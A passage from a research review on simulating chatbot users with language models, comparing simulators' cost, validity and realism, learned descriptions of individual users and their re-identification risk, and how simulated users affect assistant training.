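GPT-5.6 Sol costs more per valid conversation than UserLM-2.0 for two reasons. Each conversation, valid or not, costs about 14 cents, roughly 270 times as much as with UserLM-2.0. It also needs about seven times as many attempts to produce a valid conversation. A developer who doesn't care whether the user sounds natural would avoid most of the cost of these extra attempts. The cost estimates use the prices of comparable base models in place of prices for the trained models.

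Simulated conversations still differ greatly from real ones, and the gap widens as tasks get harder. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time when the task had one detail, 37% with five and 13% with seven, compared with 88%, 82% and 82% for real users. Nearly two in three simulated conversations might therefore be unusable for the parent with five hidden requirements. UserLM-2.0 also used a median of 59 words to convey a detail, compared with 34 for real users and 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

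The second stage of training may not have made the model more natural. The share of conversations that fooled at least one detector rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, but the average score from the specialised detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4, compared with 96.4 for real users. The general detector's score also fell, and only Pangram's rose. The second stage clearly improved task fidelity, but it also seems to have introduced new patterns that a detector can be trained to spot.

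### Learning to describe a particular user

UserLM imitates users in general. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, try to imitate one person at a time. They leave the simulated user as it is and improve its description, which has two parts: the task, and the behaviour that the person might repeat in other conversations. The process works as follows:

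1. A model reads a real conversation and writes the two-part description.
2. A second model plays the user from this description in a new conversation.
3. A judge model compares the two conversations and explains what the description missed.
4. The first model rewrites the description.

The researchers then trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved descriptions directly. When GPT-5.4 mini played users from its descriptions, a judge rated their resemblance to the real users 4.95 out of 10 on average. With descriptions by the much larger GPT-5.5, the average was 3.90. Better descriptions help, but there is still a lot of room for improvement. Training made the descriptions more concrete. For example, the model might write that a user adds constraints one at a time instead of calling the user "goal-oriented".

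Whether a description of a user carries over to a new task matters more for testing. Mehri and colleagues checked this with 147 people who had each had at least two conversations. Adding a description of a stranger's behaviour to the task made the simulation more realistic. A description from the same person's other conversation was modestly better than a stranger's. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model how people in general use chatbots, rather than how a particular person does.

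The descriptions also make it easier to recognise people. GPT-5.4 mini was given one conversation and had to pick which of four others came from the same person. It was right 44% of the time with the full conversations and 51% with UserRepGen-4B's descriptions of behaviour, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer who builds simulated users from customers' chats therefore has to treat the descriptions as personal data.

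### What assistants learn from simulated users

A detector can show that a simulated user looks real, but not whether its remaining differences from real users matter. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant in conversations with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the judges that gave the rewards. Then 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants. In each of at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side and chose the better one.

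| Simulated user during training | Win rate over the starting assistant, with people | Win rate over the starting assistant, on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | Not tested | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | Not tested | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

In tests with people, training an assistant against the role-playing model made no detectable difference, but training it against the model that had learned from real messages clearly improved it. The margin of error was about 4 points. Suh and colleagues didn't test the assistant trained with personas on people. On WildBench, where judge models score assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, personas closed a little under half of the gap between plain role-play and the model trained on real messages. The difference between using personas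 and starting with a real person's opening message was within the margin of error.

Using a larger model to simulate users helped significantly when the model was trained on real messages, but not when it was role-playing. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on real messages raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench to 75.0%.

In testing, the plain role-playing user also barely distinguished the assistant it had trained from the one trained against real messages. Judge models gave them 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 for their conversations with it. But people preferred the second assistant 57.3% of the time, and the scores were further apart, at 73.0 and 82.8, when the assistants talked to a simulated user trained on a separate set of real conversations. The assistant trained with personas again fell between them, at 76.8. The tasks weren't the same in each comparison, but the role-playing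 user seems to have been too easy to please to reveal the difference.

Gul and colleagues included this 14-billion-parameter trained user in their comparison, and only 14.1% of its conversations were valid. A simulated user can evidently be useful for training even if it often forgets part of its task. Forgetting matters more in a test, because each missing detail can count as a failure by the assistant.

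Chopra and colleagues ran a similar but smaller experiment with their evolved personas. They trained one customer-service agent on conversations with the default user and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The difference of 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 23% improvement, is within the margin of error of about 12 points. The participants saw cards that suggested what to do next, including one option to resist or question the agent, so the researchers prompted some of the difficult behaviour.

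### Can a trained user still play a chosen persona?

The models trained on real logs in these studies give developers little control over the kind of person being simulated, so a developer can't easily use them to compare a warm novice with a rude expert. UserLM, UserLM-2.0 and Suh and colleagues' trained user all take a description of the task but not of the person. Naous and colleagues leave models of particular groups, such as non-native English speakers, to future work.

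*Flipping the Dialogue* shows that a trained user responds to a description of its goal. UserLM's perplexity on the second collection was 14.9 without the goal, about twice as high as with it. This is evidence that developers can control a trained user's goal, but it doesn't show whether they can control its persona. With a prompted model, a developer can write the persona into the instructions. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) includes a prompted user of this kind, and another version in which a model updates a record of the user's internal state after each exchange.

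A simulated user's expertise may be especially hard to control. A trained model might reliably ask for quick dinners without peanuts but not keep up the misunderstandings of someone who has never cooked. Even the models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on real pupils' messages seldom made the same errors as the pupils. Tone may be easier, because the logs contain plenty of curt and rambling messages to imitate, but Suh and colleagues gave personas such as an impatient user only to their role-playing models.

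Training can also reward a model for keeping to its persona. *CustomerSim* does this for shoppers' decisions, and its simulated shoppers improved but still fell short of real ones. Another option is to use fixed rules to decide what the user reveals and when they leave, as in Chen and colleagues' simulator, and a model trained on real messages to choose the words. The rules would ensure that the peanut allergy comes up, and the model would phrase it more like a real user. The developer would still have to check that the model doesn't drop or change the facts it is supposed to reveal.
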